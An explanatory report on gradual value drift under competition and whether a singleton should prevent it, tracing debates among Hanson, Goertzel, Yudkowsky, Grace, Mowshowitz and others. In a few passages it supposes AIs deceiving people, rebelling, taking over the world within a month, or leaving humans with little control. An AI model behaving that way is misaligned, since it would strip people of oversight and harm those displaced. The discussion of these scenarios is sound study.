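# Gradual value drift through competition, and whether a single powerful AI should prevent it

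## The question and where it came from

Value drift is change over time in what the agents who shape the future ultimately want. So far those agents have been people and their institutions, but they may later include AI systems or human minds running on computers. Some writers on the long-term future expect competition among such agents to leave our descendants with values unlike ours. They disagree about how bad that would be and whether a single power, perhaps an AI, should prevent it.

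In an October 2010 blog post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson argued against trying to prevent value drift. He wrote that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world will inevitably lead to creatures whose values differ from ours and who behave in ways we dislike. He thought it "ok (if not ideal) if our descendants' values deviate from ours", as ours have deviated from our ancestors'. He thought attempting a world government anytime soon to prevent this was the worse risk.

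### A forecast, a judgement and a comparison

Those few lines make three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

The forecast that values will change applies only to a world that stays competitive and in which nobody controls the process. Hanson expected world economic growth to speed up greatly and suddenly, with machines making up most future intelligence. He was willing to call this, in a sense, a fast takeoff to "unfriendly AI", the term then used for AI whose goals conflict with human values. But he doubted there would be a local takeoff, in which one AI project outgrows the rest of the world quickly and mostly by its own means. He described that scenario as an unnoticed machine in a basement taking over the world within a month.

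The claim that such change is acceptable is a value judgement that no observation could settle. Hanson conceded that the outcome falls short of ideal, but said he accepted it because values also drifted over the generations from our ancestors to us.

Hanson compares living with drift to trying to stop it, but he limits the comparison to attempts made "anytime soon" and to world government in particular. The comparison matters only to readers who think drift is harmful, and even those who find it appalling could agree with him if they think a botched world government would be worse.

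Hanson was commenting on an essay by Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind. Commenters had been telling Goertzel that he was about to kill everybody. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputed a view he associated with the Singularity Institute for AI, a research group he had once worked with. On that view, anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race.

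Goertzel could find no careful written argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims. The first is that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. The second is that human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would soon diverge into something with little respect for human values. The third is that an AGI above a certain level would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop. The fourth is that such a takeoff would end badly unless it began from a provably friendly design. Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He wrote that human value "has evolved and morphed over time and will continue to do so". He added that it already takes several forms, and he thought it "fairly robust".

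Hanson presented himself as agreeing with Goertzel, but their reassurances differ. Goertzel's depends on human value surviving change, whereas Hanson expected behaviour we would dislike and accepted it anyway. Hanson's position is harder to hold and more interesting to test. Goertzel also did not reject central control on principle. He wanted researchers to build early AGI systems and study their ethics by experiment, so that humanity could choose its next step with better knowledge. One option he listed was an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over the human race and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

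### Values and what changes them

An agent's values are the standards it uses to rank outcomes. An agent wants some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others only as a means to something else (instrumental values). In this report, value drift means change in terminal values.

Lending at interest shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. Dante put usurers in the seventh circle of hell, and the stigma lasted well into the 1500s. Today few people object when a bank lends to a business at 5 per cent. Whether this counts as value drift depends on why people used to object. In biblical times the typical loan went to a neighbour who had met with misfortune, so charging interest meant profiting from distress. Someone who opposed interest for that reason could approve of the bank's loan without any change in terminal values, because the business is not a neighbour in trouble. But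 someone who thought interest was wrong in itself had a terminal value that most of their descendants have lost.

People are not good at telling their terminal values from their instrumental ones. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations from 2023, including one with the AI researcher Katja Grace. In Lantz's version, Grace suggests that instrumental values change a great deal while a core underneath stays fairly constant. Hanson answers that we do not know which of our goals are the core, and cannot say whether we want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. If he is right, a list of things that people once condemned and now accept does not show how far their terminal values moved.

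Attitudes to interest could have changed in at least four ways, and the same four causes apply to values generally.

One is learning and reflection. People saw what commercial credit does, or thought harder about what the old prohibition was for, and changed their minds. Someone who changes in this way can usually give a reason, and their earlier self might well have accepted it.

Another is adaptation to new circumstances. As trade grows, more loans go to merchants and fewer to the destitute, and a child born into that world picks up its attitudes without weighing any argument. Hanson thinks this happens far more than persuasion does. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says people mostly go along with their world. His large-scale example is farming, which replaced the values of foragers with those of farmers. He argues that people have partly returned to forager values as wealth has eased the pressures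 of farming life.

Selection is the process by which agents or cultures that survive, grow or get copied more come to make up more of the population. It can change which values are common without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one town forbids interest and its neighbour allows it. If the neighbour finances more ships, draws more migrants and attracts more imitators, then after some generations most people in the region live by its customs, even if no opponent of interest ever gave way. Selection also acts on AI systems. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model in small steps toward a better score on some objective. Other pressures could come to matter more, such as developers and users discarding systems that perform poorly after release.

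The fourth kind of change comes by chance, as when a persuasive preacher dies young or a prince who sets the law is in debt. Biologists use "drift" only for this kind, but "value drift" covers all four.

In real cases the causes mix. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model of societies in which everyone has an AI assistant. In the model, a point in a space of many dimensions represents the values that would serve a society best. The point moves a little at random in each period, and occasional shocks move it much further. Here chance changes the circumstances, and people's values have to adapt to the new ones.

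Hanson's forecast is about selection among competitors, but the past changes he cites to defend it came from all four causes. This complicates his appeal to precedent, because someone can be glad that their ancestors learned better about charging interest without approving of whatever wins a competition.

### Why "modest" change is ambiguous

Gradual change can be large in total even when each step is small, and a small total change can still have a large effect on how the world turns out.

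Take steps and distance. In the 2026 model the ordinary movement follows the rule

E(t+1) = E(t) + δ·η

where E is the best-suited set of values at time t, δ is the length of a step and η is a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so after n of them the typical distance from the start is about δ√n. If selection pushed every step the same way, the distance would be δn. After 10,000 steps that is the difference between 100 step-lengths and 10,000. A generation that looks only at the size of its own step cannot tell which path it is on. A town might allow a fee for late repayment, later a small charge on every loan, later any rate the market will bear, and at no point would anyone have to feel that they had abandoned their grandparents' morality.

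Whether value drift is gradual also depends on what it is measured against. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (April 2023), Hanson assumed that cultures have changed at rates roughly tracking technological and economic change, and that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries would now. That might still be gradual relative to economic growth, but it would not feel gradual to anyone living through it.

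A small difference in values can also lead to a large difference in outcomes. If two societies agreed about everything except whether a lender may take interest, one could have mortgages and bond markets and the other could not, at least in any familiar form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, defends an extreme version of this point, which he calls the "fragility of value". He argues that a future missing even one part of human values could be worth almost nothing. Different values can also lead to the same outcomes for a long time. For example, a merchant who lends to get rich and one who lends to endow a hospital may keep identical accounts for decades.

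### The singleton

Hanson contrasted drift with world government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a broader term for the alternative to drift, "singleton". *What is a Singleton* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

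A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, because it would then have rivals at its own level.

Some of Bostrom's other examples of a singleton have no ruler. A moral code could spread until it governed everyone if its followers favoured one another and could detect and punish cheats. If enough merchants refused to deal with anyone who charged interest, for example, holding out might become costly for the remaining lenders. A code would amount to a singleton if it were prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, which a ban on interest alone would not be. A singleton could also form because all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values. In that case a change of values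 would have produced the singleton, whereas a singleton is usually pictured as keeping values fixed.

Bostrom said that a singleton might contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does, and that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A singleton could therefore permit a lot of change in values, or very little. He took no view on whether singletons are good in general, but he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

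### From 2004 to the present

Bostrom first used the term "singleton" in informal remarks in 2002. In 2004, *The Future of Human Evolution* connected it to competition, arguing that unguided evolution might eliminate what we care about and that global coordination might be the only remedy. This line of thought also drew on a model Hanson built in 1998, which predicted a wasteful race to colonise space, one of the problems Bostrom hoped a singleton could solve.

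In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley describe the main topics as the likelihood of a very fast AI takeoff, the need for a theory of friendly AI, and the future of AGI and of minds copied into computers. Value drift was a side issue, but Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2013 ebook of the debate includes an exchange, "Two Visions Of Heritage", on what we should hope to pass on to our descendants.

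The 2010 posts gave the side issue more attention. Goertzel's essay appeared on 29 October, Hanson responded, and Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, soon objected to both men that losing something slowly does not make the loss smaller. The sides were less clearly divided than they look in hindsight, since Goertzel counted Bostrom, along with Hanson, among the well-informed people who did not accept the Singularity Institute's "scary idea".

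The question came up again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made advanced AI easy for the public to imagine. Hanson argued that much of the alarm was fear of the future in general. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he wrote that even without AI, our descendants would soon have values, beliefs and behaviours very different from ours. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), his essay for Quillette the same month, attributed part of the hostility to AI to prejudice against metal minds and part to fear of change. His conversations with Grace and others followed. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's post about their conversation, replied that value drift is a worry about humans as much as about AIs, and that AI makes it urgent because it speeds up all change.

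By 2025 the worry had spread to people mainly concerned with what happens after AI developers succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "value erosion" among the possible effects of competition, and cites work on how people might voluntarily hand over influence to more competent AI systems until little human control remained. In July of that year the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, and called its title question a classic one. He thought humans could not compete as workers in the long run, so he asked instead whether good values can compete even when capable AIs work on their behalf.

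That December the AI researcher Beren Millidge sorted possible futures into "AI monotheism", where one system takes all the power, and "AI polytheism", where perhaps trillions of them compete. He thought the task in the monotheistic future was at least clear, which was to align the one system that matters (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). The polytheistic future is much closer to the one Hanson had forecast in 2010, and Millidge said of it that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on".

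## The case for accepting that descendants will have different values

Hanson had described the picture behind his 2010 remarks two years earlier in "Two Visions Of Heritage", a post from near the end of his debate with Yudkowsky. He saw our main inheritance from the past as a store of innovations, including the design of cells and bodies, the design of human minds, and the habits that made hunting, farming and industrial economies work. Competition produced these innovations, and most of them accumulate piece by piece within frameworks that seldom change. Values are passed down with them. For example, a farming people might hand down both a way of storing seed grain and the belief that eating it is wicked.

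Newer layers of the store grow faster than older ones, so people rely on the newer layers when they can, as they did when farming displaced hunting. Hanson thought that within a century people might become ems, his term for human minds copied into computers. Ems would need bodies and farming habits much less, but they would still depend on the inherited design of minds and on the habits of industry. Later, someone might make AIs by moving the contents of minds into new mental architectures. Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep changing throughout.

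On this account, the living can help the future mostly by avoiding disasters, so that the store survives and grows, and they need not preserve the values of 2008. Some people might live on as ems who had escaped biological death and become "ancients" on the margins of a far richer world. Hanson doubted that future people would honour legal claims giving the ancients most of the world's income. But he thought they would probably respect modest claims, such as to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves, and a tiny share of the world's wealth would be plenty for the ancients to live on.

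If Hanson is right about where values come from, freezing today's values looks arbitrary, since a forager could have made the same case for freezing forager values. But his account relies heavily on competition to select values, and some of what it selects may be worthless or cruel. Hanson has since come to think that humanity broke its cultural evolution, as he discusses in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

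### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Hanson did not seem very upset about values changing. He asked for an example of a change that might occur, and whether Hanson would regard any changes as an overwhelming disaster. He also asked which good things Hanson expected the future to contain even if almost nobody in it valued them for their own sake.

If very few future agents share our preferences about the future, they will spend their resources on other things, and anything we consider good will arise only as a by-product. If nothing good arises that way, the future will have no value from our point of view. Yudkowsky concluded that we should take almost any risk to prevent such a future.

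Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is rather than the one he wanted. As an example of how values might change, he suggested that ems might be "only mildly upset at death, when many other recent copies still live". He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

An em might take death lightly. Suppose it copies itself in the morning so that the copy can do a day's work and then end. A day of memories is lost, but the original keeps the friendships, skills and plans they shared. An em that dreaded this as we dread death would rarely copy itself, so ems that minded less would soon outnumber it.

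This is a good example of selection changing an attitude, but it is too easy a case to meet the challenge. Death is bad for most of us largely because it ends our projects and takes us from people who love us. An em could care about the same things and still be calm about the end of one copy, because that threatens few of them. Its terminal values might not have changed at all. Someone who thinks each stream of experience matters in itself would see a loss, but Hanson gave that person no argument. He also left open which changes would be disasters, and what good would survive among people who did not want it.

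Hanson could have given a better answer. Yudkowsky had asked about "essentially arbitrary future agents", but on Hanson's account our descendants would not be arbitrary, because they would start from what we leave them. Some of what we value might also persist because it is useful, even if nobody values it for its own sake. How reassuring this is depends on how much our descendants would inherit, which is the main subject of Hanson's later arguments.

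### AI as one kind of descendant

In 2012 Hanson replied to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reproduces his reply in full. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines might surpass us at everything from manufacturing to persuasion, leave us nothing to bargain with, and incidentally destroy what we value. Hanson quoted the warning but put "descendants" where the original had "machines" and "AI". The warning still made sense, and he concluded that the worry was that our successors could be more powerful than us and want different things, which had little to do with whether they are artificial or even intelligent.

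He traced the worry to the pace of change. Values change faster when technology and the economy do, and lifespans have not shortened, so each generation lives to see more of what it dislikes in younger and more powerful people. In a later conversation, as Lantz paraphrases it, Hanson said that the world economy doubled about every 1,000 years a few hundred years ago and doubles about every 15 years today. Over a 75-year life, the economy would grow by roughly 5 per cent at the earlier rate and thirty-twofold at today's.

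Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much more certainty, and hoped to slow progress until someone could build AI with stable and desirable goals. Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians", comparing them to political totalitarians who give up economic growth to keep control. He doubted that the plan was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would require, but he granted that it should be among the options considered.

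In his Quillette essay, Hanson fairly described the underlying fear that, although change has benefited us so far, we may have been lucky. He said people who like where they are might reasonably prefer to stop, or to let a central power permit only widely approved changes. He thought this proposal might be worth considering, but complained that its supporters tend to present it as a view about AI.

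Substituting "descendants" for "AI" shows that the worry is general, but AI could still make it worse. One reader of the 2012 comment pointed out that human generations have not typically had both the means and the desire to exterminate their elders, whereas people who fear AI expect it might have both. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's fragility of value could also agree that ordinary descendants and AIs pose the same problem, and start to worry about ordinary descendants too.

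### Is it only partiality?

In the spring of 2023, Hanson talked with people who disagreed about AI, then looked for the best single explanation of who worries and who does not. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) proposes partiality, meaning how strongly a person sides with humans as "us" against AIs as "them". People who favour their own race or nation tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and to believe that each side has some shared essence. Hanson saw the same pattern in people who fear AI. They expect humans to change slowly, within limits set by a human core, and they attribute today's peace to human goodwill. They expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring, and they place less moral weight on what AIs might experience. Since these opinions need not go together, Hanson took the fact that they do as evidence that partiality drives them.

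Hanson also offered a theory of why this partiality is a mistake when he spoke to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks it likely to destroy everything of value. Hanson's university page, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates that recording to 9 May 2023 and the one with Katja Grace to 3 May. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that favouring your family or region makes evolutionary sense because it helps spread your genes or your "memes", the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. He calls such groups fertile factions. Favouring people on Earth over people in space would be infertile, because everybody's genes are still on Earth and any settlers would carry them outward. Hanson sees artificial minds as similar settlers, moving into an empty region of possible minds. They could carry our memes, though not our genes, so we would gain by counting them as our own.

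The clustering of opinions is weak evidence, because one factual belief could produce the same cluster. Someone who thinks that current methods of building AI will give it alien goals will expect it to deceive people and rebel, and will think poorly of the future it makes, however they feel about outsiders. Hanson conceded that seeing differences can cause "othering" as well as result from it. He also said that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange minds, but that this does not obviously make him wrong. Likewise, even if partiality explains other people's fears, as he argues, it does not obviously make those fears wrong.

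The evolutionary argument has a bigger gap. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who also took part in the series, objected that evolution cannot tell us which partialities we ought to have, and only moral reasoning can. He also separated wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to go on existing, which far more people would defend. Hanson may well be right that creatures loyal to their lineage will outcompete creatures loyal to their present form, but that prediction gives someone who cares about kindness or music no reason to transfer their loyalty to whichever lineage wins.

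Mowshowitz was happy to be called partial. In Lantz's account, he says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, though they are not his own. But he would be upset if his human grandchildren differed from him in the ways he expects AIs to. So he is partial to a broad range of human values, and he treats the line between biological and artificial minds as a rough guide to where that range ends. To persuade him, Hanson has to show that AIs' values would stay within that range.

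### What AIs would inherit

Hanson expects early AIs to be a lot like us, because companies will build them to fill jobs that people now do and customers will want them to behave in ways that feel comfortable. He told Grace that children pick up our values under similar pressure, since we put them in situations where they have to act as if they shared our values and eventually they do. According to Lantz, Hanson also predicts that AIs will care about our arguments, such as Plato against Aristotle or Star Trek against Star Wars, and carry them on forever. Grace objects that a chatbot can only pretend to care, and only briefly, but Hanson replies that its descendants will really care.

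Hanson thought such legacies could last because many questions have several workable answers, so an early choice can persist for a very long time, as the sites of cities and the choice of programming languages have. Where there is a single best answer, competition leads every lineage to it and their origins leave no trace. Hanson expected our AI descendants to differ from an alien civilisation's AIs about as much as we now differ from those aliens' biological ancestors. Mowshowitz saw this as a strong argument for deciding which legacies matter and trying to secure them. Hanson answered that securing them too early has a drawback, because places that refuse to change lose out to places that allow it.

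Grace was most worried about losing experience. She imagined a process that feels nothing and merely makes a number in a ledger go up, and she was sure that a world of such processes would lack whatever it is she cares about. Hanson thought the market might solve this. If customers wanted their AIs to be conscious, companies would at least make them seem conscious, and the easiest way to do that might be to make them so. He guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for a cook or chauffeur with an inner life. Grace suspected that many would prefer one without. Even if Hanson is right about what people want, markets are good at supplying qualities that buyers can check, and he says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. The market is therefore least reliable at preserving experience, which is what Grace most wanted to keep.

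Inheritance concerns where AI values start. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson expected AI values to drift along with human ones while AIs remain a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it. He agreed with Mowshowitz that, on his view, getting acceptable behaviour from AIs is easy in the short run but guaranteeing it in the long run is impossible. Inheritance is therefore a better answer for someone worried about the next few generations than for someone asking, as Yudkowsky was, what the far future will contain.

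Hanson thought people alive today could be safe among powerful agents with different values, because he does not think shared values keep the peace now. He wrote in Quillette that economists mostly credit the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval. Any coalition that seized other people's property would also have to fear becoming the next coalition's target. But he warned in the same essay that even a peaceful transition could go badly. AIs, their owners, and the owners of the land, energy and hardware they need would grow rich, but almost everyone today is outside these groups. If AI took over the economy suddenly, these people would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. They could live comfortably on a small share of a vast economy, but they would first have to own that share. Hanson therefore proposes insurance that would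 pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

### Children and posterity

Hanson often compares AIs to children. In the 2012 comment, he wrote that we teach children our values but are revolted by the idea of indoctrinating a child so thoroughly that it can never question them. In the conversation with Grace, he argued that we choose who we want to become, so it is only fair to let our descendants do the same. He asked her to imagine people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Grace pointed out that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson agreed, but said they did not try to bind everyone who came after them.

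The person who reposted the 2012 comment answered its comparison of AIs to children on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf. They argued that a nuclear weapon or a computer virus could also be called our descendant, yet nobody would conclude that we should let it find its own way, so someone has to show that AIs resemble children in the respects that matter. They also denied that leaving an AI's values alone is the respectful choice. Engineers who can build either a friendly AI or an unfriendly one decide what it will want whichever they choose, whereas parents don't design the human dispositions an infant is born with.

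This reply works well against the claim that shaping AI is brainwashing, but less well against Hanson's broader point about fairness, because an AI's designers could still choose how much room to leave for later change. Good parents make a similar choice when they teach a child to be honest but let the child choose a career.

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist made a harsher version of the complaint. According to Andy McKenzie's *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* (2024), nostalgebraist traced fear of AI to the hope of abolishing death. Earlier generations, in this account, accepted that they would die and leave the world to people they could neither fully imagine nor control. People who expect to live forever need not hand anything over, and nostalgebraist accused them of wanting to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place".

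McKenzie's best reply is that culture can change without death. People change their minds during their lives, as many did about gay marriage and civil rights, and medicine may one day help old brains stay flexible. McKenzie also noted that many people in the past believed in an afterlife, so they did not expect death to be final. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because people who believe in an afterlife still leave their property to their children when they die.

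Hanson is a good counterexample to nostalgebraist because he wants to avoid death but accepts losing control. In December 2008, three days after the post on heritage, he urged readers to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people at legal death in the hope that someone can later revive them. He expects to live on at the margins of a world that others run. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he wrote that later generations would displace earlier ones from power even if people became immortal. The complaint has more force against people who want to keep both their lives and their power. If leaders didn't die, they would have to be replaced through competition or law.

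McKenzie's other main point was that our children are human and AIs are not. McKenzie finds the writers of old books easy to relate to, and people today have basically the same DNA and develop in the same kind of womb. On this view, shared biology limits how far human values can change. Hanson thinks people are far more malleable than that, and he expects technologies such as genetic engineering to loosen whatever limits biology now sets. If they do, the difference between children and AIs will narrow, but the children may also become harder to relate to.

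### Which values, and how abstract?

Hanson questions what exactly we would be preserving. In Lantz's paraphrase of the Grace conversation, Hanson starts with someone who likes a particular song. That person may not mind losing the song if people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop if there is still music. They may even accept losing music if people enjoy something else that is complex and difficult and leaves room for skill and expression. Hanson says it bothers him that there is no principle for deciding where to stop.

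Grace answers that we have reason to preserve whatever we value. Hanson replies that we cannot find out what that is. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and this method gives precise answers only for options close to choices people have actually made. Nobody has had to choose between a galaxy with music and one with some unimagined successor to music. When Hanson considers cases that remote, he finds that he has no strong feelings about them.

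He is right that this is a problem for anyone who wants to write down human values and fix them in place. If the values are specified down to individual songs, the future can only preserve today's culture. If they are as general as "something complex", almost anything qualifies. But this doesn't show that every level of detail is equally good. We can be unsure whether losing hip hop would matter and still be certain that Grace's ledger would be a terrible replacement for everything people now enjoy. Someone trying to prevent the worst outcomes may only need judgements like the second.

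Hanson also has a limit to what he would accept. Mowshowitz asked how badly AIs would have to turn out before he wished that we had never built them. Hanson's test was whether he would rather humanity had lived on for some number of years and then gone extinct, and he said he found such judgements very hard to make. He had been similarly hesitant in December 2008, when Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power and he answered that he would think very carefully and take advice. When Mowshowitz pressed him further, he said he would be disappointed by a future that was uniform everywhere, with no complexity. The universe already looks like that to him, and he hopes for something better.

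This partly answers the question Yudkowsky had asked about disasters fifteen years earlier. Hanson wants many parts interacting in interesting ways, and he expects a large competitive economy to produce this even if nobody in it values such interaction for its own sake. He also expects descendants to keep some version of laughter, love, law and language, because each has a function. He is less sure they will keep traits that have no function, and he told Grace that these are the ones to ask about.

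Grace and Mowshowitz want much more than complexity. A future with endless intricate trade but no joy could meet Hanson's standard without meeting theirs. Hanson accepts that risk because he is more afraid of a civilisation so wary of change that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays there. Lantz suggests that the two sides are closer than they sound, since both fear drifting into a state they can't escape.

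## The case that gradual change of values is a grave loss

Yudkowsky had asked Hanson how much good the future would contain if almost nobody in it wanted good things for their own sake. Yudkowsky himself answered in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it would contain almost none. He argued that a future worth having needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals, such as the thought that a rule should bind rich and poor alike.

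He did not mean that our descendants should resemble us. If the future went well, he expected a galaxy of strange beings who enjoy things he could not begin to understand, and he had no problem with that. But he thought this would happen only if someone wanted it to. If the future did not inherit human values, he expected it to be dull and pointless. His usual example was an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which covers the universe with them.

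### How one missing value could spoil the future

The argument starts from the number of things people value. According to *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the idea, the things we want AIs to want have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specifies them would be long. But complexity does not imply fragility. Most people would still eat a stew with thirty ingredients if the cook forgot the thyme.

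Yudkowsky also claims that more than one human value is indispensable, though he says that losing some others would do less damage. He imagines a mind that has every human value except our dislike of repetition. It might work out the best possible experience and then replay it forever, as far out into space as it could reach. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because it placed no value on conscious experience. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this third case is possible.

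Yudkowsky thinks most possible goal-seeking minds would value novelty only instrumentally, as a way to find better options, whereas humans also value it terminally, for its own sake. Suppose someone moves to a town with twenty restaurants and cares only about how good dinner is. They try several, then go back to the best one every night, because exploring has no purpose once they have learned enough to choose. Humans get bored even when there is nothing left to learn, because evolution gave our ancestors a feeling where a calculation would have been enough. On this view, boredom's usefulness to our ancestors doesn't mean other minds would need it. Greater intelligence wouldn't supply it either, because a mind without boredom makes no error by its own standards.

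For the same reason, Yudkowsky expected such a loss to be permanent. People who regret a bad law can repeal it, but if nobody values variety any more, nobody will want to bring it back. He accepted that values can improve, but argued that calling a change an improvement requires a standard, and that the standards we would use exist only in human brains.

Hanson commented that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. If a process without values once produced love and music, perhaps it could produce something as good again. Yudkowsky replied that we judge evolution's path by values that evolution gave us, so the path naturally looks fortunate to us. This explains away the apparent luck, but it also means that beings at the end of some other path would be equally satisfied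 with theirs. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore about what is worth having by human standards, and he did not suggest otherwise.

Another reader compared human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions using about 8,000 separate features. If its engineers lost the list, they could build a new one, because they would still know the aim was to win. On this view, our values also just serve some deeper aim, and our descendants can work out new ones as needed. A later commenter replied that a Deep Blue with feelings, which loved those 8,000 features for themselves, would not be consoled by a better way of winning. This is a good reply, because people do not usually want friends in order to reproduce, even if friendship evolved because it helped our ancestors to do so.

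*Value is Fragile* mostly states its conclusion rather than arguing for it. Yudkowsky said the full defence would take him through three-quarters of his earlier posts. His examples also concern minds that have almost all our values but lack one completely, whereas descendants who changed a little in each generation might never lose a value so completely. One commenter guessed that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have something like our boredom, and probably would not have a sense of humour. For an AI that improved itself from careless beginnings, the same commenter rated pleasure and pain as less likely and boredom as unlikely. These are guesses, but they suggest that how a mind comes about affects which human values it shares.

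### Missing parts and small differences

Descendants might lose one of our values altogether, or they might keep them all but weigh them differently. The claim that value is fragile is much more plausible in the first case, as a simple model can show.

Suppose people care about joy and knowledge, and that the value of a future is the share of resources devoted to joy multiplied by the share devoted to knowledge. The best split is half and half, which scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Descendants who care somewhat more about joy might choose 60 and 40 per cent, which scores 0.24. By their ancestors' standards, they have lost only 4 per cent of the best possible value. But if they stop caring about knowledge and give everything to joy, the score is zero.

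This result depends on multiplying the two shares. If we instead add their square roots, so that each good matters on its own but with diminishing returns, the all-joy future keeps about 71 per cent of the best possible score. Losing a value is then serious but not a total loss. Much of the disagreement about fragility is therefore over whether goods such as joy, knowledge and variety depend on one another for their worth. Yudkowsky's example of a repeated experience suggests that they sometimes do, since a pleasure seems to be worth less the thousandth time.

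Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend fragility more systematically in *No Easy Eutopia*, which examines how hard it would be to reach a "eutopia", a future close to the best one achievable. *Is eutopia the default outcome*, a shorter piece from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, again treats the value of a future as a product of many factors, so failing badly at any of them loses most of the value. Small shortfalls also compound, so a future that achieved 90 per cent on each of twenty factors would have only about 12 per cent of the possible value.

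*No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if few do. It argues that a plausible easygoing view is surprisingly hard to construct, and concludes that most achievable value probably lies in a narrow range of outcomes. But a future with only 12 per cent of the best possible value might still be far better than the present, if the best possible future is as good as these writers think.

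Values can also differ in a less obvious way, when two agents agree about familiar cases and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Let U be the score we would give a possible future and V the score our descendants would give it. Suppose that the two never differ by more than a small amount ε, for any future at all. Our descendants choose v, the future that scores highest on V, and we would have chosen u, which scores highest on U. Then

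U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because the scores never differ by more than ε, and the middle step holds because v is the descendants' favourite. So by our scores, their choice is at most 2ε worse than ours, however powerful they are. For a small change in values to be disastrous, the two sets of scores must differ greatly somewhere, even if they match in every situation anyone has met so far.

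Goodhart's law is that a measure which usually tracks what we want tends to stop doing so when people optimize hard for it. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers the "extremal" version of this law the nearest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of value. Two sets of values may agree over the options people face now, but they could easily be far apart over some of the many more options a powerful agent can search. If so, the agent's favourite future could be as worthless to us as one picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because someone still has to show when and why the agreement would break down.

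Image recognition offers some evidence on both sides. Grace compares the usual examples of fragility to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learns from many pictures of faces also makes errors, but they are usually slight enough that the result still looks like a face. She expects AI that learns human values from examples to make similarly slight errors. However, when researchers adjust an image to make part of a trained network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and patterns that mean nothing to a person. So a system can be reliable on ordinary pictures and still respond most strongly to absurd ones. A small change in values is therefore more dangerous if someone later pursues the changed values to an extreme.

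### Losing the future slowly

In 2010, Nesov applied this way of thinking to gradual change and called Goertzel and Hanson's attitude "value deathism". By "deathism" he meant that people who do not want to die, but believe death is almost impossible to avoid, persuade themselves that it is not really the end or that it is a good thing. Nesov objected that whether we can avoid death and whether death is bad are separate questions. He thought people were making the same mistake about values by accepting drift as fine because it seemed so hard to stop.

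He also thought that the slowness of drift misleads people. Almost anyone would see a sudden change in what the world's rulers want as a moral catastrophe, whereas a gradual change feels normal. But if both end with the same agents pursuing the same goals, the future is equally far from what we would have wanted.

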